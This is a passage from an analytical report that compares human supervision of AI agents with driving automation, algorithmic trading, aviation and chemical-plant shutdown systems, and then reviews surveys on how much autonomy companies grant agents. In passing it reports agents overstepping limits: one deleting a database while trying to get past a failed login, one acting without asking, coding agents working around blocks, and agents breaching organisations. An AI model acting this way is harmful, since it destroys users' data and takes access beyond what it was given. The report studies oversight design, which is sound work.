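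Level 2 also suits the seller because the driver remains responsible. Mercedes customers could legally send text messages while Drive Pilot was on. With the Level 2 system that replaced it, they are responsible for the car's mistakes even if their attention wanders. Partial autonomy can therefore last as a product even after drivers have stopped supervising it effectively.

Strong sales are therefore no evidence against the safety claim. Google's testers enjoyed the car even though they ignored the road. Sellers can respond by monitoring the driver. BMW's Level 2 system, for example, will not set off from a traffic light if its camera finds that the driver isn't paying attention, but a camera can't tell whether drivers have understood what they see.

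The safety claim rests on good evidence that drivers stop watching the road and need seconds to return their attention to it, but this evidence does not show that supervised cars crash more often than ordinary ones. A tired driver may be safer with a system that holds the lane, even if it makes her less attentive. Settling this would require comparing crash rates for similar drivers on similar roads, with and without the automation.

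### Why an agent can wait when a car can't

A developer who watches the billing agent's log while the agent works is like a Level 2 driver. If she does something else until the agent asks her a question, she is more like a Level 3 driver. But her position is much easier than the driver's because the agent can usually stop and wait. If she takes 20 minutes to answer, she loses 20 minutes. She can spend ten of them reading the log to understand the situation again, which Google's testers had no time to do.

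The developer can also undo most of the agent's work, but a driver who takes over too late can't undo what the car has already done.

One person can also look after several agents, whereas nobody can be ready to take over ten cars within three seconds. Suppose each agent needs a three-minute answer from a developer every half hour. Ten agents would take up all her time. If better agents needed an answer only every two hours, she could in principle look after 40. In practice she would manage fewer because some questions would arrive together, but a waiting agent does no harm. This gives companies a commercial reason to keep people involved. Carmakers lack that reason because a supervised car still occupies one driver for the whole journey.

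With 40 jobs under way, though, the developer will remember little about any of them when a question arrives. Three minutes may be too short to recover the context, and she may answer without it.

### Where the parallel with driving holds

Supervising an agent in real time is no easier than supervising a partly automated car. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands late in a session than early on. Agent sessions also last far longer than most drives, and users can leave while the agent works, whereas a driver has to stay in the car. The Nuro engineer whose agent ran overnight was not going to stay up to read its log.

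Live monitoring can also be too slow. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. Most drivers in the takeover experiments could have responded in that time, but only after a warning, and the agent gave none.

Waiting for the agent to ask is less tiring, but it depends on the agent recognising its own limits. This is simpler for a car. BMW could confine its Level 3 system to dry motorways above 3°C, and sensors can check for rain and cold. No sensor measures whether the instruction "clean up the old accounts" is ambiguous. An agent that oversteps without asking, as GPT-6.1 Astra did, is like a Level 3 car that drives into a construction zone without asking the driver to take over.

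Improving these systems makes both problems worse for a time. A supervisor has less reason to watch an agent that fails once in 1,000 sessions than one that fails once in ten. In Huang and colleagues' model, a slightly better AI could make a worker switch abruptly from doing a task herself to handing it over unchecked. Pilots have long had a similar problem with autopilots.

### Agent work in which the middle could last

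Partial autonomy seems most likely to last where the agent works on a copy and a person makes decisions at a few set points. Programming is the clearest case, and drafting contracts or preparing a budget could work the same way if the reviewer can judge the result much faster than she could produce it. No one has to watch continuously, because the agent works inside its limits much as a Level 4 car drives inside its zone. One session can also combine unsupervised work with strict approval of the few actions that reach customers, just as one car can have features at different levels of automation.

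Partial autonomy that needs constant supervision is unlikely to last in live conversations. A company that pays someone to watch each customer service chat as it happens saves almost nothing compared with having that person answer. It will probably copy driverless taxi companies instead, letting the agent settle simple requests alone, capping refunds at perhaps $50, and passing other requests to staff. This can work because a customer can safely wait a minute for a person.

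Approving 300 drafts a day is the least promising arrangement. If one draft in 100 is wrong, the employee has to find three errors among 300 drafts every day. The company may keep her in the role even after she has stopped reading, because customers or regulators want a person to be responsible. That would be the kind of partial autonomy Level 2 drivers buy, in which someone who has stopped paying attention is still responsible. A company that wants real supervision would do better to have her read the 30 riskiest replies closely and hold the others for an hour, so that a complaint about one can stop the rest.

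Some work can't safely pause halfway, such as the script that corrects balances in the live database, but a company can often make such work easier to interrupt. If the script has 300 accounts to correct, it can do them in batches of ten, finishing each batch before starting the next. The developer can then check the first batch and stop after any later one without leaving an account half corrected.

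## How trading, aviation and process control took people out of the decision loop

Long before AI agents existed, stock exchanges, airlines and chemical plants had to decide when to let a machine act without waiting for a person. The useful questions for each industry are which decision people gave up, what made that worth paying for, which controls replaced the person, and whether buyers, regulators or an accident led to those controls.

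### From the trading floor to the algorithm

Until October 2006, people on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) traded most of its listed stocks by hand. The exchange then opened its quotations to fully automatic trading. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010), the NYSE took an average of 10.1 seconds to carry out a small order in January 2005 and 0.7 seconds in October 2009. Over roughly the same period, daily trades in its listed stocks rose from 2.9 million to 22.1 million, and the average trade shrank from 724 shares to 268.

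An investor still decides to sell 100,000 shares, but an algorithm now splits the sale into hundreds of small orders and chooses when, where and at what price to place each one. Investors gained speed and often lower costs. Regulation also pushed the market towards automation. In 2005 the SEC removed rules that had protected the NYSE's manual quotations from faster competitors. The NYSE's share of trading in its own listed stocks fell from 79.1% to 25.1% in under five years. Gwern and Hendrycks expect companies that keep a slow human step to lose to faster competitors, and in this case a regulator's decision exposed the NYSE to that competition.

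### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

At 2:32 p.m. on 6 May 2010, a large investor began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, futures that follow the S&P 500 index of large US companies. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the investor could have arranged one large sale, handed the job to a broker or managed it personally. Instead, the investor chose an algorithm that sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

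Selling in proportion to volume makes sense only when high volume means many buyers, and volume also rises when traders pass the same contracts back and forth. The regulators' joint report, quoted in Mother Jones' *What Caused Flash Crash* (2010), found that traders were doing this that afternoon. Suppose 20,000 contracts change hands in a minute, so the algorithm sells 1,800 in the next. If rapid reselling lifts the volume to 100,000, the algorithm sells 9,000, although nobody new wants to buy.

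*Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010) gives the personal views of an SEC adviser who worked on the investigation. It reports that orders to buy E-minis fell from about 100,000 contracts in the morning to 15,000 by 2:40 p.m. and about 1,000 a few minutes later, and that the price dropped by more than 5% in under five minutes.

An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds at 2:45:28. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reported that selling then eased, buyers returned and prices began to recover. A person could hardly have diagnosed the problem and ordered a pause that quickly. The investor's algorithm, which had no such safeguard, kept selling until 2:51.

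Trading firms then pulled out of individual shares. They later told Berman's team that they had been hitting their own risk limits or no longer trusted their data. Some shares traded for a penny or less. Procter & Gamble had fallen by 23% when the market lacked what Berman called "a mere $25MM" to buy it, and its loss later reached 36%. Each firm's limits protected that firm, but they triggered at different times and left the market short of buyers when it most needed them. A firm that pays for control over its own system may therefore make things worse for everyone else.

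### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about 10% of trading in listed US shares. Its automated order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how the router failed. In July 2012 a technician installed new code on seven of its eight servers but missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work. The eighth server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That function originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when an order was complete, but Knight moved the counter in 2005 and never retested the old code. The new software reused the setting that switched the old function on.

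On the morning of 1 August, 212 customer orders reached the eighth server. The server did not register when an order had been filled, so it kept sending new ones. In 45 minutes Knight made more than 4 million trades, or about 1,500 a second. It ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost over $460 million.

Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails naming the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened, senior employees saw a large position building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but nothing stopped the router when the account passed it, and the monitoring screen did not display the limit. Engineers then tried to repair the router while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers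 that were working correctly, which activated the old function on those servers too.

If the unwanted positions grew at a steady pace, they passed $2 million within about a second. A limit that blocked further orders at that point would have stopped the router almost immediately, but it might also have interrupted ordinary trading on a busy day.

Knight had good commercial reasons to install such a limit, since it bore the loss itself. It had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not check whether similar errors could occur in its others. The controllability argument relies on buyers learning from their losses, and Knight learned too little from this one. It merged with another trading firm within a year of the larger loss, so its competitors may have learned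 more from that loss than Knight did.

### Which trading controls came before the accidents

The SEC had anticipated this danger in January 2010, when it proposed Rule 15c3-5, which requires brokers to check orders automatically before they reach an exchange. A broker must block any order that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or that looks like a mistake. With narrow exceptions, the broker must control these checks itself rather than rely on a customer's assurances. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) gives an example of why the checks must come first. If a faulty algorithm sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, and staff take two minutes to notice, it will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

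| Step | Date | Relative to the flash crash | Relative to Knight's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC proposes automatic checks before each order | January 2010 | 3 months before | 2½ years before |
| SEC approves pauses in single stocks | June 2010 | 5 weeks after | 2 years before |
| Automatic checks become compulsory | July 2011 | 14 months after | 1 year before |
| SEC approves price bands | May 2012 | 2 years after | 2 months before |
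| SEC calls for rules on kill switches | September 2013 | 3 years after | 13 months after |

The flash crash sped up the introduction of trading pauses for single stocks, which White & Case's *SEC Approves New Exchange Rules Addressing Extraordinary Stock and Market Volatility* dates to 10 June 2010. These halted trading in a stock whose price moved 10% within five minutes, and were later replaced by price bands. Nazareth, Citera and colleagues (2012), in *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Plan and Circuit Breakers Approved*, explain that for most large stocks the band runs from 5% below to 5% above the average price of the previous five minutes. If that average is $100, nobody can trade the stock below $95 or above $105. If quotations stay at the edge of the band for more than 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes. The bands prevent the kind of mistaken trade that had sometimes set off the earlier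 pauses.

Price bands would have given limited protection against Knight's router, because much of the damage came from the number of trades. In about half of the 154 affected stocks, the SEC did not find that Knight's trades had contributed to price moves of more than 5%. Even a larger move could have stayed inside a band that follows the price, because it was spread over 45 minutes.

The compulsory checks were the right protection, and they had been law for a year when Knight's router failed. Knight's compliance staff had conducted a review that mainly listed the firm's existing controls, and decided that it already met the rule. In October 2013 Knight paid $12 million to settle what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule. The penalty was less than 3% of the firm's loss from the error.

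A kill switch lets someone cut a malfunctioning system off from the market. Knight had no procedure for when its engineers should do this, so they spent the 45 minutes looking for the fault. According to Markets Media, an industry group proposed that exchanges cut off any broker whose trading exceeded a preset volume. In September 2013, after a technical failure interrupted trading in Nasdaq-listed stocks, the SEC (2013) announced that the exchanges would write rules for such switches. FINRA's *Self-Regulatory Organizations Response to SEC for Strengthening Critical Market Infrastructure* shows that the stock exchanges had by then discussed a common switch for a year without agreeing on one. Stopping a faulty broker protects everyone who trades, but an exchange loses business if it shuts a broker out by mistake.

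### What pilots handed over

Airline pilots have given up three kinds of decision. An autopilot makes the constant small corrections that hold an aircraft's course, height and speed, which spares pilots hours of tiring work. Automatic landing brings the aircraft down in fog that hides the runway, so the airline doesn't have to cancel or divert the flight. Flight-envelope protection, which Airbus introduced on the A320 in the 1980s, limits what pilots can make the aircraft do. If a pilot pulls the control stick fully back, the computers raise the nose only as far as the wings can still support the aircraft.

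Regulators examine these systems before airlines may use them, whereas a company can deploy a coding agent on the day it goes on sale. Designers also had to decide what happens when a system fails. A pilot who can't see the runway can't take over seconds before touchdown, so aircraft that land in the thickest fog carry duplicate autopilots so that the landing can continue if one fails. At cruising height pilots have more time, so after a serious fault the system usually hands control back to them.

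### The handover on Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 216 passengers and 12 crew. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the readings began to disagree. According to AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012), the autopilot disconnected and the flight controls switched to alternate law, a mode without the protection that normally prevents a stall. An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. The captain had left the cockpit, and two copilots were at the controls.

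The pilot who was flying raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds, the Flight Safety Foundation reports. French investigators attributed his excessive movements to the shock of the autopilot disconnecting. According to FlightGlobal's *David Learmount discusses the AF447 crash*, a lack of training in high-altitude handling made this worse, and the crew did not apply the drill for unreliable airspeed. The speed readings recovered within about a minute, but by then the aircraft was stalling. It fell from 35,000 feet into the Atlantic within four and a half minutes, according to AeroSafety World (2012), and everyone on board died.

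The autopilot and the stall protection both needed reliable airspeed readings, so the same fault disabled both, though neither had malfunctioned. The pilots had to fly by hand, at an altitude where they had little practice, with one of their main instruments wrong. Other crews had met the same fault in similar aircraft and kept control, so the handover did not make the crash inevitable. But the copilots first had to work out what had gone wrong, while the drivers in the takeover experiments received a clear instruction to do something they did every day.

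### Why airliners still carry two pilots

Airlines once employed navigators, radio operators and flight engineers in the cockpit, and removed each when equipment could do their work. The autopilot now flies most of the route, so manufacturers have proposed having only one pilot at the controls for some or all of the flight. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) studied two versions. In what it calls "extended minimum-crew operations", one pilot flies during the cruise while the other rests. In single-pilot operations, as EASA defines them, no other pilot is in the cockpit from take-off to landing.

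In June 2025 EASA paused its research on single-pilot operations. Its report concluded that, with current cockpits, an equivalent level of safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated", according to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-Pilot Operations Research* (2025). This standard requires those who want to remove a pilot to prove that doing so is safe, so the finding doesn't show that one pilot would be more dangerous. AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* reports that before it reconsiders, EASA wants cockpits with systems that manage the pilot's workload and monitor the pilot's health.

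A second pilot protects against different problems from those an autopilot solves. AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) reports that EASA thought current technology could not adequately reduce the risks of a pilot falling ill, tiring or becoming drowsy, or of having no second pilot to check decisions. Suppose a pilot becomes incapacitated once in a million flying hours. If airlines fly 50 million hours a year with one pilot at the controls, about 50 aircraft a year will have nobody able to fly them. With two pilots whose illnesses are unrelated, both would be incapacitated in the same hour about once in a trillion hours.

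A resting colleague provides less protection than one already in the other seat. On Air France 447, the captain came back about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected and had to make sense of a situation he had not seen develop. The flight also shows that two pilots can both fail, since two were at the controls throughout.

If a pilot costs an airline $200 an hour, removing one from a flight of 180 people saves about $1.10 per passenger per hour, which is modest compared with the possible loss. But an airline that saved that much on every flight could undercut its rivals, so competition alone might eventually have removed the second pilot. Because the minimum crew applies to all airlines, none of them loses customers to a competitor that flies with fewer pilots. Under a rule like this, the companies in the earlier example, which each dropped approval because the other had, would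 have kept it.

### Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation"

In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge described the position the Air France copilots would later face. Her short paper, which Mitchell and colleagues build on, drew mainly on industrial control rooms, where a few people supervise an automated process such as making steel or chemicals.

She wrote that designers automate a plant partly because they consider its operators unreliable. But designers' own mistakes become a major source of operating problems. Designers also leave the operator with the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. Usually the operator has to monitor the machine and take over when it isn't working, and automation makes people worse at both.

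Operators who rarely control a process by hand lose the skill. They tend to overcorrect where a practised operator would make a few well-judged adjustments. Yet they need more skill than usual when they take over, because something has probably gone wrong. Their understanding fades too, since people learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the results. Bainbridge warned that the automated plants of her day depended on operators who had learned under manual control, and that later generations would not have that experience. Operators also need an up-to-date picture of the process. Before computers, she noted, some arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing.

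Watching is no easier, since research on attention had found that even highly motivated people can't watch a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. Designers therefore add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm is broken. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. The company also asks the operator to check a computer that it installed because the computer does the job better. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, the operator can judge only whether the results look acceptable. The billing developer is in the same position when an agent gives her 40 edits that she could not have written as quickly.

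Bainbridge's remedies depend on how quickly a fault needs a response. If it needs one within seconds, the response must be automatic and reliable. If engineers can't achieve that and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the company should not build the plant. For slower faults, the design should make trouble visible. A good controller can hide a growing leak by pumping harder until it reaches its limit, so the system should also report when it is working unusually hard. Operators should control the process by hand for a short time in each shift or practise on a simulator. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has anticipated, so training should teach general strategies as well as set responses.

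Her last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may require the greatest investment in training that person. A company that compares costs and benefits will be tempted to cut the training as faults become rarer, just as it reviews an agent less when the agent improves.

Bainbridge's paper argues from existing research and does not measure how much these effects matter. It gives good reasons to doubt that a person can act as a backup for a machine, but it does not show that plants were safer before automation.

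### Shutdown systems that don't wait for the operator

Chemical plants and refineries follow Bainbridge's advice about fast faults. In a typical plant, one computer runs the process, for instance by adjusting a valve to keep the pressure in a vessel near its target. If the pressure drifts, an alarm sounds and an operator can respond. If it reaches a fixed limit, a separate shutdown system automatically closes off the supply. The shutdown system has its own sensors, computer and valves, so a fault that disables the normal controls is unlikely to disable it too.

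Suppose the pressure gets out of hand once every ten years and the shutdown system fails on one occasion in 100. Together they allow a dangerous overpressure once in 1,000 years. Now suppose the two systems share a pressure sensor, and that a sensor stuck at a normal reading causes half of the incidents. In those cases the shutdown system never sees the problem. The yearly chance of an accident becomes

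0.1 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.01) ≈ 0.05

which is one accident every 20 years. Sharing one cheap part has made the plant 50 times as dangerous. Air France 447 lost its autopilot and its stall protection to a shared cause of this kind. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations and the files it has read from auto mode's check for a similar reason, although the check and the agent are still both language models.

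A shutdown costs money, so plants also guard against false alarms. A common arrangement uses three sensors and shuts the plant down when at least two show that the limit has been passed, so one faulty sensor can neither cause a shutdown nor prevent one.

Operators sometimes override a safety system when they shouldn't. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, emergency pumps started automatically to replace cooling water that was escaping through a stuck valve. The operators misread their instruments, thought the reactor held too much water and cut the flow, and part of the core then melted.

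A shutdown system may also sit idle for years without anyone learning whether it still works. At the Buncefield fuel depot in England in 2005, a gauge stuck while a tank was filling with petrol. An independent switch should have stopped the filling, but it did not work because staff had left off a padlock it needed. The tank overflowed and the vapour exploded. Plants therefore need to test their shutdown systems regularly, which is easy to neglect while nothing goes wrong.

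Companies installed automatic shutdowns to protect their own plants before any law required them to, but they did not always maintain them. A gas leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, and an explosion killed 23 workers at a plastics plant in Pasadena, Texas, in 1989. After these accidents, the US government adopted a process safety rule in 1992 that, among other things, requires companies that handle large amounts of dangerous chemicals to inspect and test their emergency shutdown systems.

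### Google's data-centre cooling

Google's data centres are a closer parallel to AI agents, because a learned model took over. In 2016 Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, announced that its models had cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40%. The models recommended settings for the cooling equipment, and operators decided whether to apply them. The operators found that this took too much effort, so Google let the system act directly, as DeepMind explained in a 2018 post on its safety-first approach to industrial control.

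Every five minutes the new system reads thousands of sensors. Its neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use. The system discards combinations with uncertain predictions and picks the one that should use the least energy while staying inside safety limits. Before applying the settings, a separate control system at the data centre checks them against the operators' own limits. Operators can switch the new system off at any time, and control then returns to fixed rules.

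Google reported that the savings grew from about 12% at first to about 30% after nine months. These figures can't be compared with the earlier 40% to work out how much the extra autonomy was worth, because the 40% was a maximum and came from a different system. Google also kept the model within a narrower range of settings than the equipment allowed, accepting smaller savings for the sake of safety.

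This example supports the controllability argument better than any other from these industries, because no accident or law forced Google to install those limits. But Google was both the developer and the buyer, it understood the system better than most customers understand an agent, and an overheated data centre would have damaged its own business first.

### What replaced the person

| | Decision people gave up | What buyers gained | What replaced the person | What brought the controls in |
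|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share trading | Timing, size and price of each order | Speed and lower costs | Checks before each order, price bands, automatic pauses | Regulators, some before and some after the losses |
| Airliners | Steering in the cruise, landing in fog, some commands near the aircraft's limits | Less tiring flights, fewer diversions | Duplicate computers and fixed limits, with two pilots in reserve | Regulators, by approval before use and changes after accidents |
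| Chemical plants | When to shut down in an emergency | Protection for staff and equipment | A separate shutdown system | Companies, then law after disasters |
| Google's cooling | Cooling settings every few minutes | Lower energy bills | Fixed limits, a second check on site, ordinary rules as a fallback | Google itself |

These industries no longer rely on a person to approve each action. People set limits in advance, and the machine that enforces them works best when it is independent of the machine it limits. The automatic pause at the Chicago exchange worked, while Knight's $2 million limit, which depended on someone watching a screen, failed.

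Companies' own demand for control helped produce these limits, but it was not enough where the damage could spread. When trading firms protected themselves, they left the market without buyers. Regulators had to set the price bands and the minimum crew size, and act on shutdown systems that companies had neglected. Regulators were often slow, and the Knight case shows that a company can believe it is complying with a rule when it isn't. Losses led to rules for everyone on risks that experts already knew about.

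### Where the comparison with AI agents fails

These machines did narrow jobs, and engineers could define a dangerous state in advance. Pressure, airspeed, share prices and temperature are numbers, so a simple device can compare them with a limit. A company can control some of a billing agent's work the same way, by capping refunds at $50 each and stopping the balance script after 500 changes. But a numerical limit can't determine whether an email reveals a customer's private information or whether new code opens a security hole. A person or another AI model has to judge that, which brings back the missed errors and shared mistakes that a fixed limit avoids.

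When something blocks a coding agent, it often looks for another way to do the same thing, whereas an autopilot doesn't try to get around computers that refuse its command. Users value agents for getting past obstacles, but the PocketOS agent deleted a database while trying to get past a failed login. Engineers can list most of the ways a valve can fail, but they can't list all the ways an agent might use a general tool such as a command line. The flash crash shows that even simple machines can behave in ways their designers didn't expect when many of them interact, so companies that connect large numbers of agents should expect even more surprises.

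Aviation and process control also had time to learn. Airlines fly the same type of aircraft for decades and improve their procedures after each accident investigation. Google could collect nine months of experience with one cooling system in a building it owned. AI companies replace their models every few months, so a company that buys agents may change models twice in the same nine months.

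## Whether buyers allow less autonomy where more is at stake

Most companies that buy AI agents decide for themselves which actions a person must approve, unlike airlines, which can't choose how many pilots to carry. If these buyers compare costs as in the formulas above, they will check an agent more often when its mistakes are expensive. Anthropic's usage data and surveys of executives show that many do, but mainly for actions that look dangerous in themselves.

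### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic used two sources of data for its February 2026 study. In Claude Code it could follow whole sessions, but people use that product overwhelmingly for programming. Its public API, through which thousands of customers run their own agents, covers many more kinds of work, but there Anthropic could study only single tool calls and could not link them into sessions.

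Anthropic took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the API and had Claude score each from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A risk score of 1 means nothing bad follows if the action goes wrong, and a 10 means it could cause substantial harm. An action scores low on autonomy if the agent seems to be following explicit instructions, and high if it seems to be working independently. This differs from counting the actions between human decisions, since an agent that spends three hours on a detailed list of instructions could take many actions and still score low.

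About 73% of the calls appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. When Anthropic grouped similar actions and averaged their scores, few groups scored high on both risk and autonomy.

| Group of actions | Average risk | Average autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
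| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Deploying fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |
| Hiding code that steals access keys | 6.0 | 8.0 |

The last group had the highest average risk of those Anthropic listed, and its autonomy was also among the highest. Anthropic believes that many of the riskiest groups come from security tests, but it can't see whether an action was real, and it doesn't know whether anyone executed the cryptocurrency trades.

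The small number of risky, autonomous groups is weak evidence that buyers are cautious. If 5% of actions were risky and 20% were highly autonomous, only 1% would be both even if buyers ignored risk when granting autonomy. If buyers were cautious, risky actions would tend to be less autonomous than others. The examples in the table tend to fit this pattern, but Anthropic chose them from the extremes. It also left out groups with too few calls or customers, so an unusual agent at a single hospital would not appear.

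The averages don't show how often a person was involved in the irreversible actions either. Irreversible actions made up 0.8% of the sample, or about 8,000 actions. If people were involved in them as often as in the rest, about 2,200 went ahead with nobody involved. The true number could be close to zero if buyers reserve their attention for such actions. It could also be higher, since Claude sometimes overstated human involvement.

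Companies surveyed by Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software, reported that people verify 69% of their agents' decisions. Anthropic's similar figure of 73% measures something different, because Anthropic counts a developer who typed the original request as involved even if she never checked the result.

### Complex work and dangerous work

A complex task need not be dangerous, so Anthropic's finding that people are involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones does not necessarily contradict the idea that buyers supervise more closely when more is at stake. Writing a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for a computer, is very hard, but a bad, unreleased compiler harms no one. Paying a $100,000 invoice takes one action and may be impossible to reverse.

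The 67% rate of human involvement on complex tasks is compatible with almost any level of caution about dangerous actions. Suppose five of every 100 actions on complex tasks are dangerous. The overall rate would be about 67% whether a person was involved in all five and 65% of the others, or in only half of the dangerous actions and 68% of the others. Anthropic did not publish involvement by risk and complexity together, so outsiders can't tell these cases apart.

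The Claude Code figures have the same limitation, because Anthropic did not separate sessions that touched live systems from those that didn't. Experienced users skip manual approval more often than new ones and also interrupt more. They may auto-approve harmless work and approve the rest by hand, as the Gusto engineer does when he works on live infrastructure.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports growing support for choosing the form of oversight by a task's length and its stakes. Length and stakes can favor different forms of oversight, as in the billing session, which is long and mostly harmless but includes a few risky actions.

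*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which documents 30 agent products, reports that agents ask for approval selectively, depending on the task's risk. Five of the 30, including OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, have a mode for watching critical actions live. Some of the caution in usage data may therefore come from products' default settings rather than from buyers' decisions.

### What companies let agents do

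EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026) has the most direct evidence on whether buyers allow less autonomy where more is at stake. EY, an accounting and consulting firm, worked with Oxford Economics between 17 July and 19 August to survey 1,754 senior leaders at large organisations that already used agents. Of these organisations, 83% used agents for lower-risk internal tasks such as summarising documents, 60% used them for work with customers, and 41% let them make or approve material business decisions. Fewer let them start financial transactions (21%) or sign and carry out contracts (19%).

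Fear of mistakes probably explains part of this decline, since 55% of respondents named agents' reliability or judgment among their top three barriers. But language models are especially good at summarising documents, so buyers would have used them for that first even if nobody had worried about risk. And when an agent starts a payment, a person may still have to release the money.

The consulting firm Deloitte surveyed 501 business leaders between April and June and found that 15% had deployed AI agents at scale. Many of these companies used the agents for low-risk, low-return work, according to News Anyway's *Most Businesses Struggle with Agentic AI Adoption, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026).

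Four other surveys seem to disagree about how much autonomy companies allow. Plumb's *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (2026) reports a decline in that share, based on a survey by VentureBeat, a technology news outlet. Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* covers a survey by the security company Illumio that suggests autonomy is growing. In a survey by the IT consultancy Avanade, covered in Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, most managers said that AI already worked without routine review. A survey by the IT company TCS (2026) produced a much lower number than any of the other three.

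| Sponsor | Who answered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| VentureBeat | 140 readers and panel members in August, who chose to take part | Agents may change live systems after automated tests alone, or will within a year | 56% of those using autonomous agents, down from 75% in July |
| Illumio | 1,100 IT and security decision-makers | AI takes actions that would have needed human approval a year ago | 70% |
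| Avanade | 3,600 business decision-makers at companies with over $500 million in revenue | AI acts within set rules without routine review, or finishes processes without approval | 54% to 59%, depending on the type of AI |
| TCS | 1,333 senior leaders in 25 countries | Agents carry out decisions without approval in several functions or business areas | 10% |

The billing company could belong to the majority in both the Illumio and the Avanade surveys and still keep a person in charge of everything that reaches customers. It counts towards Illumio's 70% because its agent now runs tests without permission, which it could not do a year ago. It counts towards Avanade's figure because an older program matches payments to invoices without anyone checking, and Avanade asked about five types of AI, including predictive analytics and process automation, which companies used long before they had agents.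 The company isn't part of VentureBeat's 56%, because a colleague must approve every change to the live billing service, or of TCS's 10%, because the agent works only in software development.

The survey results are closer when the questions are more alike. Of the VentureBeat respondents who used autonomous agents, 32% already allowed unreviewed changes to live systems for some low-risk agents or changes, and another 24% were building towards it. In Illumio's survey, about three in ten would let an agent change a live system without anyone checking its work.

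The share of leaders who accept autonomy rises sharply when conditions are attached. *Enterprise AI Agent Adoption Hinges on Guardrails, Caylent Finds* (Millares, 2026) reported that 98% of enterprise leaders would let agents change live systems by themselves with the right safeguards, according to research by Caylent, a company that helps businesses move to the cloud. Agreeing was easy because respondents could imagine whatever safeguards they liked. It is more informative that only 2% refused regardless of safeguards, which suggests that hardly any companies object to autonomy in principle. *Agentic AI Moves from Pilot Phase to Production* (Campus Technology, 2026) reported from the same research that companies were starting with work whose impact they could control.

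Most of these sponsors sell controls or advice, so they benefit when executives worry that AI has more autonomy than they can oversee. Respondents also describe company policy, which staff may not follow. In a survey of 1,001 US technology executives for the software company Workato, six in ten agreed that their IT department had not formally approved most of the agents in use. According to Estado de Minas' *Executivos de TI esperam responder por falhas de agentes de IA* (2026), business units and employees had set up a third of the agents without IT supervision. In Avanade's survey, a manager at a Canadian healthcare company admitted uploading company information to an AI app despite understanding the security implications.

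### Whether the summer's incidents changed buying

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests. VentureBeat's July and August surveys might show how buyers reacted. Among respondents whose companies used autonomous agents, the share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%. Among those who made final purchasing decisions, the share allowing or planning to allow unreviewed changes fell from 88% to 61%.

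The fall from 75% to 56% may partly reflect who answered. VentureBeat surveyed different people each month, about 108 in July and 140 in August, and they chose to take part. If these were random samples, chance alone would be unlikely to produce a fall that large. In an earlier survey in the series, which Machine Learning Times described, the share was two thirds, so July may have been unusually high.

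VentureBeat's data give another reason for doubt. The share of respondents using OpenAI's tools for testing agents rose from 31% in July to 59% in August. Companies rarely adopt a product that quickly, so the July and August respondents probably differed in other ways too. If the rise was real, it weakens the idea that the incidents put buyers off, since more of them were using tools from the company whose agents had attacked Hugging Face.

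Buyers don't always become more cautious after their own failures. About half of the July respondents had released an agent or AI feature that passed internal tests and then failed in use. Renascence's *85% of companies burned by an AI mistake are racing to cut* (2026) reported that these companies were moving faster than others towards removing human approval. They may use agents more, which would give them both more failures and more reason to automate. VentureBeat doesn't claim to know why its August respondents were more cautious.

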